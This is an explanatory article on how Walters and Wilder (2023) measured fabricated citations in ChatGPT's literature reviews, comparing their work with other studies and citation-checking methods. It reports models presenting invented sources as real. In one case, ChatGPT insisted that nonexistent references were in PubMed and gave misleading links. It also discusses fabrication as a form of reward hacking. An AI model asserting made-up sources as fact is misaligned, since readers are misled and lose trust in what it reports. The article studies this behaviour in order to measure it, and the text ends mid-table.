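# How Walters and Wilder (2023) Measured Fabricated Citations in ChatGPT's Writing

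## What did Walters and Wilder set out to measure?

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, measured how often the chatbot ChatGPT lists sources that do not exist. In April 2023 they had two versions of it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics. They then searched for each of the 636 works listed at the ends of the reviews. They could find no actual work matching 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's. The journal *Scientific Reports* published the study on 7 September 2023.

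William H. Walters was then a librarian at Manhattan College in New York. Esther Isabelle Wilder is a sociologist at Lehman College and the CUNY Graduate Center, and her research includes students' quantitative literacy and trends in scholarly publishing, according to her profile at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They checked the citations as a librarian would, by looking up each one.

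### The two models in spring 2023

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed requests in prose. OpenAI released it in November 2022, saying it had built the program by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, a few weeks before Walters and Wilder generated their texts. GPT-3.5, which fabricated citations at a much higher rate, was free, while GPT-4 cost an individual subscriber $20 a month.

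Both are large language models, which learn from a huge body of text to predict the next word. In spring 2023 ChatGPT had no search function. Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli (2023) noted in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations* that its training data ran only to 2021 and that it could not directly access the internet. When a user asked for a bibliography, ChatGPT therefore wrote the entries the same way it wrote prose, by repeatedly predicting a likely next word.

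### Why a model can list a work that does not exist

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, for example, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, for recent papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, again without search. The model gave a neatly formatted citation for a nonexistent 2010 article by four authors in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. The journal is real, and so are some of the author names and the opening words of the title, which seem to come from separate publications. The rest of the title and the numbers are made up.

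A language model tends to fabricate citations when a record appears too seldom in its training text for the model to reproduce it. Niimi had GPT-4.1 recommend 100 computer science papers and compared the ones that existed with their true records. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a stand-in for how often its record appears in the training text. The correlation was strong (r = 0.75), and the model reproduced the records of papers cited more than about 1,200 times almost verbatim. Journals, volumes and page numbers needed far more repetition than titles and first authors before the model got them right. The sample is small and from one field, so the exact threshold deserves little weight.

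In 2023, Walters and Wilder guessed that ChatGPT might try to recognise bibliographic data and copy it exactly, producing fabrications when the recognition failed. They reasoned that if it only predicted words, one might expect all its citations to be wrong in some way, yet many were right. Niimi's results show that a separate recognition mechanism is unnecessary to explain this. A model that only predicts words will still copy a record that was common enough in its training text, and will garble or piece together the rest.

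Rarity explains why the right record is missing, but not why the model writes a wrong one instead of stopping. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. In this literature, a hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, and a fabricated citation is one kind.

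Part of their explanation is statistical. Take a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. One can turn any language model into a test-taker by marking a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that, apart from correction terms that are usually small,

(error rate when writing) ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test).

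No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so a model whose training text lacked the fact does badly on the test and must make errors when it writes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

References fit that account only partly. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the source of the birthday result, Kalai and Vempala (2023) pointed out that publications tend to appear more than once in training text, and their analysis gave no statistical reason why such training must lead to invented references. The explanation therefore depends more on the other part of Kalai and colleagues' argument, which is about scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right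 scores *p* on average and admitting ignorance scores zero, so developers who optimise for these scores get models that guess. Walters and Wilder's prompt asked for a minimum number of sources, which probably also encourages guessing.

### Citations, and what can be wrong with them

Walters and Wilder use *citation* to mean an entry in the list of works at the end of a text, so a work that a generated paper mentions four times counts once. They called a citation *fabricated* if they could find no actual work that matched or nearly matched it in both title and author. They counted every other citation as *real*, even if some of its details were wrong. The fabrication rate is the share of all citations that are fabricated.

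A *substantive error* is a wrong detail in a real citation, such as its author, date, journal or page numbers. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) includes a GPT-3.5 citation with the right authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume and pages. Under Walters and Wilder's definitions, this is a real citation with substantive errors, and readers can still find the article by searching for its title.

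A *formatting error* is a departure from APA style, the American Psychological Association's citation rules, which ChatGPT uses by default. The most common one is capitalizing every word of an article title. A missing publisher name also counts as a formatting error, even though a wrong publisher name counts as a substantive error.

### Six earlier counts

Walters and Wilder found six earlier papers that had systematically counted fabricated citations. Day's 2023 article in *The Professional Geographer* dealt with geography. The other five were medical: the paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues; *Learning to Fake It* (Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu, 2023); *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality* (Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues, 2023); *Accuracy of Information and References Using ChatGPT-3* (Wagner and Ertl-Wagner, 2024, online since 2023); and a small rheumatology paper by Hueber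 and Kleyer. The figures below are the ones Walters and Wilder tabulated.

| Paper | GPT version | Field | Texts | Citations | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.5 | Geography | 5 | 18 | 94% |
| Gravel and colleagues | 3.5 | Medicine | 20 | 59 | 69% |
| Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | 3 | Radiology | 88 | 343 | 64% |
| Hueber and Kleyer | 4? | Medicine | 3 | 19 | 58% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 3.5 | Medicine | 30 | 115 | 47% |
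| Athaluri and colleagues | 3 | Medicine | 50 | 178 | 17% |
| All six | | | 196 | 732 | 51% |

Walters and Wilder added the question mark. The two entries marked "3" almost certainly refer to GPT-3.5 as well, given what OpenAI wrote about ChatGPT's origin. Walters and Wilder also write "GPT-3.5" when describing the radiology test in their text.

A spread from 17% to 94% is very wide for what was probably much the same software over a few months. Some of it comes from tiny samples, and some could come from the teams' rules for deciding that a work did not exist, which differed quite a bit.

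In February 2023, Gravel and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 medical questions and, after each answer, asked for its sources. They planned to have experts rate how pertinent those sources were, but they could not find the first six articles, so they checked whether the works existed instead. They took up to three citations per answer, searched PubMed (an index of medical literature) by title and authors, and then tried the journal's website. They found nothing for 41 of the 59 citations. Existing articles cited with wrong details counted as real, including five with major errors such as the wrong authors.

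The fabricated citations looked plausible. Of all 59 citations, 56 named a recognised organisation or an author who had already published on a related topic. When the researchers told ChatGPT that they could not find two of its references, it replied that both were in PubMed and supplied links, but these led to unrelated publications.

Athaluri and colleagues used a looser test of whether a cited work existed. Five researchers separately searched Scopus, PubMed and Google for each citation's DOI (a permanent identifier for online documents), its title and the full reference, and counted any trace of the article as proof that it was real. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.959 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The DOI was dead or belonged to something else in 69 of the 178 citations, but the researchers found 41 of those works anyway. They counted the other 28,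 or 16% of the total, as fabricated. If they had counted every citation with a bad DOI, the rate would have been 39%. The 17% in the table covers only journal articles, and matches 28 of the 168 citations that remain after excluding seven websites and three books.

Lenience can't be the only reason, though, since Gravel and colleagues also forgave wrong details and still got 69%. Topics probably matter too. Athaluri and colleagues had ChatGPT propose the 50 research topics, which may have favoured well-covered subjects. Bhattacharyya and colleagues deliberately varied the subject and got rates from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, though with only about a dozen citations in each field.

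The checking in that last paper is the closest to what Walters and Wilder did. Two researchers with experience of systematic reviews independently searched Medline, Google Scholar and the Directory of Open Access Journals, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They counted "authentic but inaccurate" citations separately from fabricated ones. Of the 115 citations, 54 were fabricated, 53 were real but contained errors, and 8 were correct in every detail. The prompt had required a PubMed number for each work, which a normal bibliography doesn't include, so each citation had an extra detail that could be wrong.

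The remaining rules were simpler. Wagner and Ertl-Wagner counted the 219 citations they could not find through an internet search. In *Catching ChatGPT cheaters*, Day described the method to Fox News as checking the references "up on the internet".

So the pooled 51% is unreliable. Medicine supplied 714 of the 732 citations, and the radiology test alone supplied nearly half. Without that test the pooled rate falls to about 39%, and without Athaluri and colleagues' paper it rises to about 62%. The other 18 citations came from geography, so there were none from subjects such as history or economics.

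None of the six had compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who ran their prompts on 12 April 2023, explicitly left open how much GPT-4 improved matters. A research letter in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2023 also compared the two models, but it too dealt with medicine. It put the share of fake articles at 98% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-4, according to Links Medicus' *GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show low accuracy in citing journal articles* (2023).

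### What they asked, and why

Walters and Wilder gave both models the same 42 topics, most of them outside medicine, and put four questions to the resulting citations:

- Does the cited work exist?
- If it does, are its details right?
- Does the entry follow the basics of APA format?
- If it includes a hyperlink, does the link lead to the work?

Walters and Wilder focused mainly on whether the cited works existed. When an article or chapter was fabricated, they also checked whether the journal or book named as its source was fabricated too. They examined formatting and links only briefly, and they did not test whether a real work supports the sentence that cites it. Wagner and Ertl-Wagner had tried something similar with radiology questions, and judged that only 47 of the 124 works they could find contained enough background to answer the relevant question.

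Walters and Wilder give practical reasons for measuring fabricated citations. Researchers are used to trusting software, and nobody recalculates the output of a statistics package by hand. Walters and Wilder think that habit is wrong for generative AI, and that scientists need to learn how far they can trust such tools. Scientists would then have to revise that estimate as the tools improve, so the rates from April 2023 would become outdated.

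Walters and Wilder also had students in mind, which helps explain why they asked ChatGPT for the kind of paper a first-year composition course requires. A student who knows that ChatGPT makes up sources may do the literature review properly, or at least check ChatGPT's list of sources and build on it. Knowing this also helps teachers, because a citation to a work that doesn't exist is a good sign that ChatGPT wrote the essay.

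Their last reason is addressed to developers. They argue that citations are a special type of text, for which predicting and paraphrasing do harm. A title may read just as well with one word replaced by a more common synonym, but it no longer works as a search string. Among the real citations, only 6% of GPT-3.5's and 3% of GPT-4's had wrong titles. Those figures may understate the problem, since a citation whose title was paraphrased too heavily to count as a near-match would have been classified as fabricated.

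## How were the 84 papers and 636 citations produced?

### Topics and prompt

Walters and Wilder picked 42 questions like those students write about in first-year composition, the introductory writing course at US universities. The topics include the health effects of e-cigarettes, the side effects of China's one-child policy, the original purpose of Stonehenge, the effect of Brexit on the UK economy, the origin of the idea of purgatory, and the pros and cons of molten salt reactors. Most of the questions call for a broad overview, like a Wikipedia article. Walters and Wilder avoided specialized science because first-year papers usually avoid it.

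Walters and Wilder put each question into the same prompt, asking ChatGPT to "act as an academic researcher" and write a paper of about 2,000 words, with citations in parentheses and a bibliography of at least five scholarly sources, such as journal articles and books. The prompt's format follows advice from Stephen Atlas, a marketing professor at the University of Rhode Island who wrote *ChatGPT for Higher Education and Professional Development* (2023). Walters and Wilder opened a new chat for each topic so that one paper couldn't influence the next, and generated all the texts in the first week of April 2023.

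At that time, ChatGPT's replies were too short to hold a whole paper. When the text broke off, Walters and Wilder typed "Please continue", sometimes more than once, and the model continued from the same point. But if they typed it when the paper was nearly finished, ChatGPT sometimes added text after the bibliography, with or without new references. They suspected that ChatGPT treated the request as a complaint about the first version.

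Walters and Wilder discarded everything after the first bibliography. Otherwise the number of citations would have depended partly on when they happened to type "Please continue". As a result, the fabrication rates leave out some references that a real user would have seen.

### What ChatGPT wrote

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated papers | 42 | 42 |
| Mean length in words (range) | 834 (596–1,207) | 1,003 (638–1,397) |
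| Citations | 222 | 414 |
| Mean citations per paper (range) | 5.3 (2–11) | 9.9 (5–17) |
| Papers with at least 5 citations | 30 | 42 |
| Journal and other articles | 128 | 255 |
| Books | 78 | 126 |
| Book chapters | 10 | 23 |
| Websites | 6 | 10 |

No paper came close to 2,000 words, and 12 of the GPT-3.5 papers cited fewer than the minimum of five sources. But Walters and Wilder classed 93% of the cited works as scholarly rather than popular, and judged all of them, including the fabricated ones, at least broadly relevant to the topic.

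The average GPT-3.5 paper has 2.4 real citations and 2.9 fabricated ones, while the average GPT-4 paper has 8.1 real and 1.8 fabricated. GPT-4's fabrication rate is about a third of GPT-3.5's, but because its bibliographies are longer, it still produces about 60% as many fabricated citations per paper.

Walters and Wilder kept one GPT-3.5 paper in the data even though it included a warning that its references were only "sample bibliography entries" and did not represent actual sources. That seems a bit harsh, since the paper didn't present those works as real. But a typical GPT-3.5 paper has only about five citations, so dropping this one would change the 55% fabrication rate by about a percentage point.

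Five other papers were written as empirical studies, with invented methods and results. One, by GPT-4, included correlation coefficients, regression coefficients and *p* values. Walters and Wilder treat all five as failed literature reviews, but their prompt never used the words "literature review". It asked for a paper from an academic researcher, and academic researchers also write papers about their own experiments. A clearer prompt might have avoided this problem.

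### One paper per topic and model

The fixed prompt makes the comparison between the models quite convincing. Both got the same questions in the same words in the same week, so topic and wording can't explain why one fabricated 55% of its citations and the other 18%. The prompt is also roughly what a student in a hurry might type, although real students vary their wording and ask follow-up questions.

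Walters and Wilder generated only one paper per topic with each model. ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt would have produced a different paper the next time, possibly with different references.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models without search, mostly small or mid-sized ones, on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI. Each prompt was run three times, and a program compared the resulting 69,557 citations with three databases. Citations that a model gave in at least two of the three runs matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared in only one run.

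The true contrast may be smaller. Some of Naser's prompts had the models choose from a supplied list of papers, which are presumably real and likely to come up again in the next run. If the repetition figures include those answers, they exaggerate how well repetition identifies real works. The overall figures seem to include them, because 41.7% of all citations failed to match, compared with 55.0% when models had to name classic papers from memory and 74.1% when they had to name recent ones.

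A second run in April 2023 would probably have replaced many of the fabricated citations with different fabricated ones. Walters and Wilder's data are therefore a poor guide to fabrication rates on any single topic, such as how often GPT-4 invents sources about Stonehenge.

The overall rates are more reliable because they average over 42 topics. If the citations were independent, the standard errors would be about 3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2 for GPT-4. Citations in the same paper aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, but even standard errors three times as large would not explain the 37-point gap between the models.

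### Broad topics and well-known books

The topics probably made the task easier. Purgatory and Stonehenge have large literatures, and the prompt set no limits on publication dates, so ChatGPT could cite famous older works. Niimi found that models reproduce the records of highly cited papers far more accurately than those of less-cited ones.

Naser also found that all ten models did worse when asked for recent papers than for classic ones. In AI, which has a huge amount of text online, 26.6% of citations failed to match, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls. Naser cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated more references on less familiar mental disorders. A student who had a narrow topic or needed recent sources would probably have got worse results than Walters and Wilder did.

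These comparisons are more useful than Naser's absolute rates, which depend heavily on how strict the matching is. To pass, a citation had to score at least 80 out of 100 for similarity of title, authors and year. Failure rates then ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a cut-off of 65, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. The lower cut-off is probably closer to Walters and Wilder's rule, which accepted near-matches. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the citations that scored between the two cut-offs, and it found 71.

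The prompt also named books as acceptable sources, which greatly lowered GPT-3.5's overall fabrication rate. GPT-3.5 fabricated 73% of the articles it cited but only 23% of the books, so a prompt that asked only for journal articles might well have produced a rate closer to 73% than to the overall 55%. This would have mattered less for GPT-4, whose fabrication rate was 18% both overall and for articles alone.

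### Does asking for sources lead to fabrication?

A model that must list five sources but can recall only three may make up the other two. If so, Walters and Wilder's prompt caused some of the fabrication they measured.

Naser's prompts without a request for citations explicitly told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations are the whole cause of fabricated citations. But the result shows only that the models can follow an instruction, and we can't infer from it what they do when nobody mentions sources.

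Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran a better test, and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before any model answered. The 900 questions dealt with US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of them concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third had no real source to cite. Twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered each question under four conditions:

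- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, without any mention of sources;
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.

Three of the twelve models were base models, trained only to predict text. The other nine had also received some of the training that turns a base model into an assistant, as ChatGPT has. Those nine fabricated at least one citation in 34.2% of answers when given the question alone and in 73.7% when the prompt requested citations. Asking for a long answer raised the share only to 45.5%, so length explains just a small part of the increase. The base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, and their rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%.

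The exact levels are uncertain. An AI judge with web search checked the citations that databases could not confirm, and about one in five of its "fabricated" verdicts in a hand-checked sample were wrong. The increase was smaller, from 31.7% to 57.2%, before Naboulsi corrected for citations that the databases had wrongly accepted.

A bigger obstacle to applying this to ChatGPT's 55% and 18% is that Naboulsi counted answers with at least one fabricated citation, whereas Walters and Wilder counted individual citations. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being fabricated, an answer with one citation has a 40% chance of containing a fabrication, and an answer with two has a 64% chance.

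Some of Naboulsi's effect comes from the request producing more citations. Across all twelve models, it raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. In a larger analysis with fifteen models, Naboulsi estimated how much more the request raised fabrication in assistant models than in base models. Holding the number of citations constant cut that estimate from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. So the request probably does more than add citations, but nobody can use the jump from 34% to 74% to correct Walters and Wilder's rates.

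The questions about well-known works are the closest to Walters and Wilder's topics. On these, the request raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 16% to 45% across all twelve models, while asking for a long answer barely changed it. Fabrication can evidently rise even when good sources exist. One plausible reason is that the request set a minimum of two, so a model that can cite the work in question correctly may still have to supply another.

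Walters and Wilder asked for at least five citations per paper, which probably affected GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. GPT-3.5 averaged 5.3 citations and often fell short of five, so it may have invented some to get closer to the minimum. GPT-4 averaged nearly ten, so the minimum can't have forced most of its citations. Part of the gap between the two models' fabrication rates could therefore come from the prompt, but this is a guess. Higher targets also don't hurt every model. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) found that survey-style prompts asking for eight citations instead of five helped Claude Sonnet and hurt Qwen 2.5.

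Naboulsi's main experiment also included no commercial models like ChatGPT. In a pilot with one such model, asking for a long answer and asking for citations both increased fabrication, and length had the larger effect. Walters and Wilder asked for 2,000 words and five sources, so their prompt made fabrication more likely in both ways.

Walters and Wilder could have given ChatGPT the option of not citing a source when it was uncertain. In Naboulsi's experiment, a note about uncertainty cut the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 29% to 8% on questions about obscure works. Much of that drop came from citing less often, as the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% across all questions. The note might help less if the prompt also requires a minimum number of sources. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed but also required at least eight,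 and most of the citations they gave from memory still failed to match.

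## How was each citation checked, and when did it count as fabricated?

### The search

For each of the 636 citations, Walters and Wilder recorded the full reference, how many times the generated paper mentioned the work, and whether the work was scholarly or popular. They also sorted the citations into articles, books, chapters and websites, using "website" only for web content that didn't fit another category.

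They then looked for each work in Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, the Directory of Open Access Journals, PubMed, Scopus (a large index of journal articles), WorldCat (a shared catalogue of library holdings), journal and publisher websites, and other sources. The list includes every database and search method that three of the earlier medical papers used. Amazon and WorldCat matter because about a third of the citations were to books.

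A citation counted as real if any source had a match or near-match in both title and author. If none did, Walters and Wilder made a final check by browsing the cited journal volume or issue and searching the publisher's website.

The final check mainly protects against calling a real work fabricated because the search engines missed it. Looking only in the cited issue would not have been enough, since 34% of GPT-3.5's citations to real articles and chapters had a wrong volume, issue or page number. The publisher's search page can still find an article when ChatGPT cites the wrong issue.

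Searching many sources helps for the same reason. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) looked up the titles of 1,119 references in three databases for *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for programs that check citations. Flagging every reference missing from at least one database wrongly flagged 73% of the real papers, while flagging only those missing from all three wrongly flagged 5%. The stricter rule also missed three quarters of the bad references, but many of those were real works with wrong details, which Walters and Wilder would not have called fabricated.

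Checking by hand also removes many false alarms. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, used software to find suspicious references in papers from computational linguistics conferences. The software flagged 2,950 papers in which at least one reference title had no close enough match in the databases. The researchers then checked these by hand and confirmed a hallucinated reference in only 295 of them. Fabricated citations are far more common in ChatGPT's output, so false alarms would make up a smaller share of the citations flagged there, but a program would still flag some real works.

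### Four invented examples

Suppose that J. Hartley and M. Osei published "Feasting and ritual at Stonehenge in the late Neolithic" in the *Journal of British Prehistory* in 2012. The authors, the article and the journal are all invented for this example. ChatGPT might cite the article, or something like it, in any of these ways:

- Hartley and Osei, with the right title, but in the *Wessex Archaeology Review*. This is a real citation with a substantive error, because Walters and Wilder explicitly treated a wrong journal as an error and not as evidence of fabrication.
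- Hartley and Osei, "Feasting and ceremony at Stonehenge in the late Neolithic". One word is wrong, so this is presumably a near-match, and therefore a real citation with an error in the title.
- Hartley and Osei, "Moving the bluestones to Wessex", which nobody has written. This citation is fabricated, even though both authors exist.
- P. Lindqvist and R. Baptiste, with the right title. This is also fabricated, because the authors are entirely different.

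Requiring both the title and the author to match makes sense. Gravel and colleagues had found that ChatGPT's fabricated citations often name researchers who really work on the topic, so a matching author alone is weak evidence that the cited work exists. A generic title such as "Social media and mental health" can also match by coincidence.

But the verdict on Lindqvist and Baptiste seems harsh, because the title is distinctive and anyone who searched for it would find the article. Sakai and colleagues would accept this citation if its other details were right. They called a reference hallucinated if they found no corresponding paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. The machine learning conference ICML is also more lenient. According to Kim and colleagues, its 2026 instructions define a reference as hallucinated only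 if no document has a title even close to the one cited, and they explicitly exclude swapped author lists.

Other definitions are stricter than Walters and Wilder's. *CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark for reference checking, counts a citation as a hallucination even if only the venue is wrong, so the citation to the *Wessex Archaeology Review* would count. Two teams could therefore check the same bibliography without error and report very different hallucination rates.

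### Errors, formatting and links

Walters and Wilder looked for substantive errors only in real citations, since a fabricated one has no true record to compare it with. They counted wrong details as errors, as well as omissions that could make the full text hard to find. For 12 early works such as the *Summa Theologica*, they ignored the publisher and edition, which makes sense for books that have appeared in many editions.

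Some substantive errors were fairly harmless. A common one with older works was giving the date the text went online instead of the original publication date. Most errors in author names were also minor, such as attaching one author's initials to the next author on the list.

Walters and Wilder checked the formatting of both real and fabricated citations. They looked for violations of APA's own rules, such as using initials instead of first names, and for missing elements that nearly every citation style requires. They counted a missing publisher as only a formatting error, which makes sense because readers can usually find a book without it, whereas a wrong publisher could send them to the wrong place. They ignored missing italics, because ChatGPT's output didn't include any, and details that differ between recent editions of the APA manual, such as the place of publication.

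Finally, they recorded whether each citation included a hyperlink and whether it led to the cited work. Links were a poor sign that a work exists, since GPT-3.5 included them in 18% of its fabricated citations but only 5% of its real ones. Formatting doesn't help either, because real and fabricated citations had the same kinds of formatting errors.

### Weak points of the rule

Walters and Wilder don't say how close a near-match has to be. Language models often paraphrase, so a citation can be anywhere between a perfect copy and a complete invention, and a title with one changed word can pass one reasonable cut-off but fail another. Sakai and colleagues calculated the similarity of two titles from the number of characters one would have to change to turn one into the other, and treated a score below 0.9 as suspicious. Changing "ritual" to "ceremony" in the Stonehenge title gives about 0.88,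 so their software would have sent it for a manual check, whereas the formula described below easily accepts it.

Without a threshold, whether a citation counts as fabricated depends on the checker's judgement. Walters and Wilder don't mention a second person coding the same citations and, unlike Athaluri and colleagues, they report no agreement figure. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education papers, a second reviewer searched again for doubtful works. The audit also required evidence of invented details before calling a reference hallucinated, so a failed search was not enough.

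An agreement figure would be most informative for the near-matches, because two people are much more likely to disagree about whether a partly wrong title is close enough than about whether a famous book exists. Walters and Wilder did publish their data file with the article, so anyone who doubts a verdict can look up the citation.

Walters and Wilder also had no category for uncertain cases, so they counted any work they couldn't find as fabricated. This is quite safe for journal articles, because only 2% of the fabricated articles were attributed to a journal that doesn't exist. In nearly every case, they could search the contents of a real journal.

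Failing to find a book chapter is weaker evidence of fabrication than failing to find a journal article. Library catalogues often list a book without its chapters, and its table of contents may not be online. Walters and Wilder describe a final check of journal issues and publishers' websites, but they don't mention looking at the contents pages of books. They classified 23 of the 33 cited chapters as fabricated, and for 7 of those they concluded that the book didn't exist either. The other 16 citations name real books, so someone with a copy could check whether the chapter exists.

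Even if all 23 chapters existed, the fabrication rate would fall only from 55% to 51% for GPT-3.5 and from 18% to 14% for GPT-4.

### A formula instead of a judgement

Zhao and colleagues replaced the human judgement with a score. They gave four models 144 questions under five different prompts, without search, and got 17,443 citations. A program looked up each one in Crossref, which registers DOIs, and in the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and compared the citation with the records it found:

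s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' last names, *y* the agreement of the years and *v* the similarity of the venues, each between 0 and 1. The value of *y* is 1 if the years match, 0.5 if they differ by one, and 0 otherwise. The program labelled a citation "existing" if its best score was at least 0.85, and "fabricated" if the score was below 0.60 or the program found no record. It labelled citations with scores in between "unresolved".

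The table applies the formula to the Stonehenge citations, on the assumption that each has the right year. For the invented title, the assumed closest record is an article from the same year by other people in another journal, with a title similarity of 0.60.

| Invented citation | t | a | y | v | s | Zhao and colleagues | Walters and Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong journal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | Existing | Real |
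| One wrong word in title | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | Existing | Real |
| Real authors, invented title | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | Fabricated | Fabricated |
| Right title, different authors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Unresolved | Fabricated |

A perfect title is worth 0.60, so a citation with the right title can never count as "fabricated" under this formula. A citation with no matching authors can never count as "existing", because the other three terms add up to at most 0.80. When everything except the title is right, the score is 0.40 + 0.60*t*, and the citation passes if *t* is at least 0.75. This defines a near-match precisely, though other choices would be just as defensible.

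How a citation with an invented title is classified depends on what the database contains. Suppose the closest record were another article by Hartley and Osei from the same year, again with a title similarity of 0.60 and in a different journal. The score would rise from 0.51 to 0.71 and the citation would become "unresolved", although a person would see at once that it was a different article.

Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of the program's labels by hand, using Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They agreed with 75 of them, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.63. The program was right on 31 of the 32 citations it labeled "existing" and 29 of the 33 it labeled "fabricated". Most of the disagreement came from the 35 "unresolved" citations, of which the checkers judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, and couldn't settle the other 15.

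This makes a single fabrication rate hard to state. With the basic prompt, the program labelled 38% of Claude Sonnet's citations existing, 16% fabricated and 46% unresolved. The fabrication rate is therefore 16% if the unresolved citations are left out of the fabricated count and 62% if they are all included. Splitting them in the proportions found in the hand check gives about 37%. Walters and Wilder avoided most of this problem by searching for each work themselves. They must have had some doubtful cases too, but they used only two categories, so readers can't tell how many.

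When Zhao and colleagues asked for works from a limited range of years, typically the last five, the share of cited works that the program could confirm existed fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. The models nearly always gave dates within the range. Gaps in the databases' coverage of recent papers may explain part of the drop.

Another prompt told the models not to claim access to memorised training documents. It had little effect on how many citations existed, but the models left out DOIs more often, and some citations moved from "existing" to "unresolved". The program's labels therefore depend partly on how much information a model gives the checker. A person who can search the open web for a title relies much less on a DOI.

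### When the lookup itself fails

An automated check can also fail because the database doesn't respond. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics and used a program to look up the citations in PubMed and Crossref. For 24% to 43% of the citations, depending on the model, the request failed, so the program couldn't determine whether the work was in the databases.

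Counting these failed lookups as missing works raised the share of answers with a hallucination from 74.2% to 89.8%. The whole difference comes from 78 answers whose only fault was a citation the program couldn't check. Neither figure is comparable with Walters and Wilder's rates, because both include hallucinations of any kind and 45 of the questions deliberately mentioned something that doesn't exist.

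Even a completed lookup can miss a real work. Allaf and Ozcan note that PubMed and Crossref don't reliably cover preprints, scholarly books, clinical guidelines or journals outside their indexes. But when they looked up by hand all 143 DOIs from the 69 answers with no confirmed citations, they found none in either Crossref or the DOI system. A DOI that doesn't resolve is good evidence that a citation is fabricated, but Athaluri and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes attaches one to a real article.

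### A partial recheck of the 2023 data

Kim and colleagues turned the journal article citations in Walters and Wilder's data into 341 test items for citation checkers. Of these, 139 were fabricated and 172 were real with no substantive errors. The other 30 cited real works but gave the wrong title (13), authors (12) or journal (5), and Kim and colleagues relabelled them as hallucinations. They left out 34 citations of real articles with errors only in the date, volume or pages, because their classification had no category for them.

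Their own program, bibtex-updater, looks up references in databases including Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar. It flagged all 139 fabricated citations and wrongly flagged only 13 of the 172 error-free ones (8%). The language model Qwen3-235B, which judged the citations from memory, also flagged all 139 fabrications, but it wrongly flagged 86% of the error-free citations.

Three years later, a different search in partly different databases confirmed none of the articles that Walters and Wilder had called fabricated, which is good support for their labels. The 13 false alarms came from discrepancies such as different subtitles, punctuation, or online and print dates, not from missing articles.

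The program also missed 12 of the 30 relabelled citations, 9 with wrong authors and 3 with wrong titles. In each case it had found the real article, which is consistent with Walters and Wilder's decision to count these citations as real. Kim and colleagues call the wrong-author errors "swapped authors", but the errors were probably small, since Walters and Wilder required the authors to match at least closely.

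A flag from the recheck doesn't distinguish an invented article from a badly garbled reference to a real one, because the program flagged 10 of the 13 real articles with wrong titles. Some of the 139 could still be real articles with heavily paraphrased titles. A person would have to compare each one with the closest actual article to find out.

Kim and colleagues left out books, chapters and websites because the databases the checkers use can't reliably find them. As a result, about 55 of the 195 fabricated citations, including all 23 chapters, had no second check.

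## How far do the results depend on the method, and do they hold for newer models?

The overall fabrication rates are averages across four types of work that differ a lot. Walters and Wilder give the percentages and the totals, so readers can calculate the numbers of fabricated works.

| Type of work | GPT-3.5: fabricated | Rate | GPT-4: fabricated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 93 of 128 | 73% | 47 of 255 | 18% |
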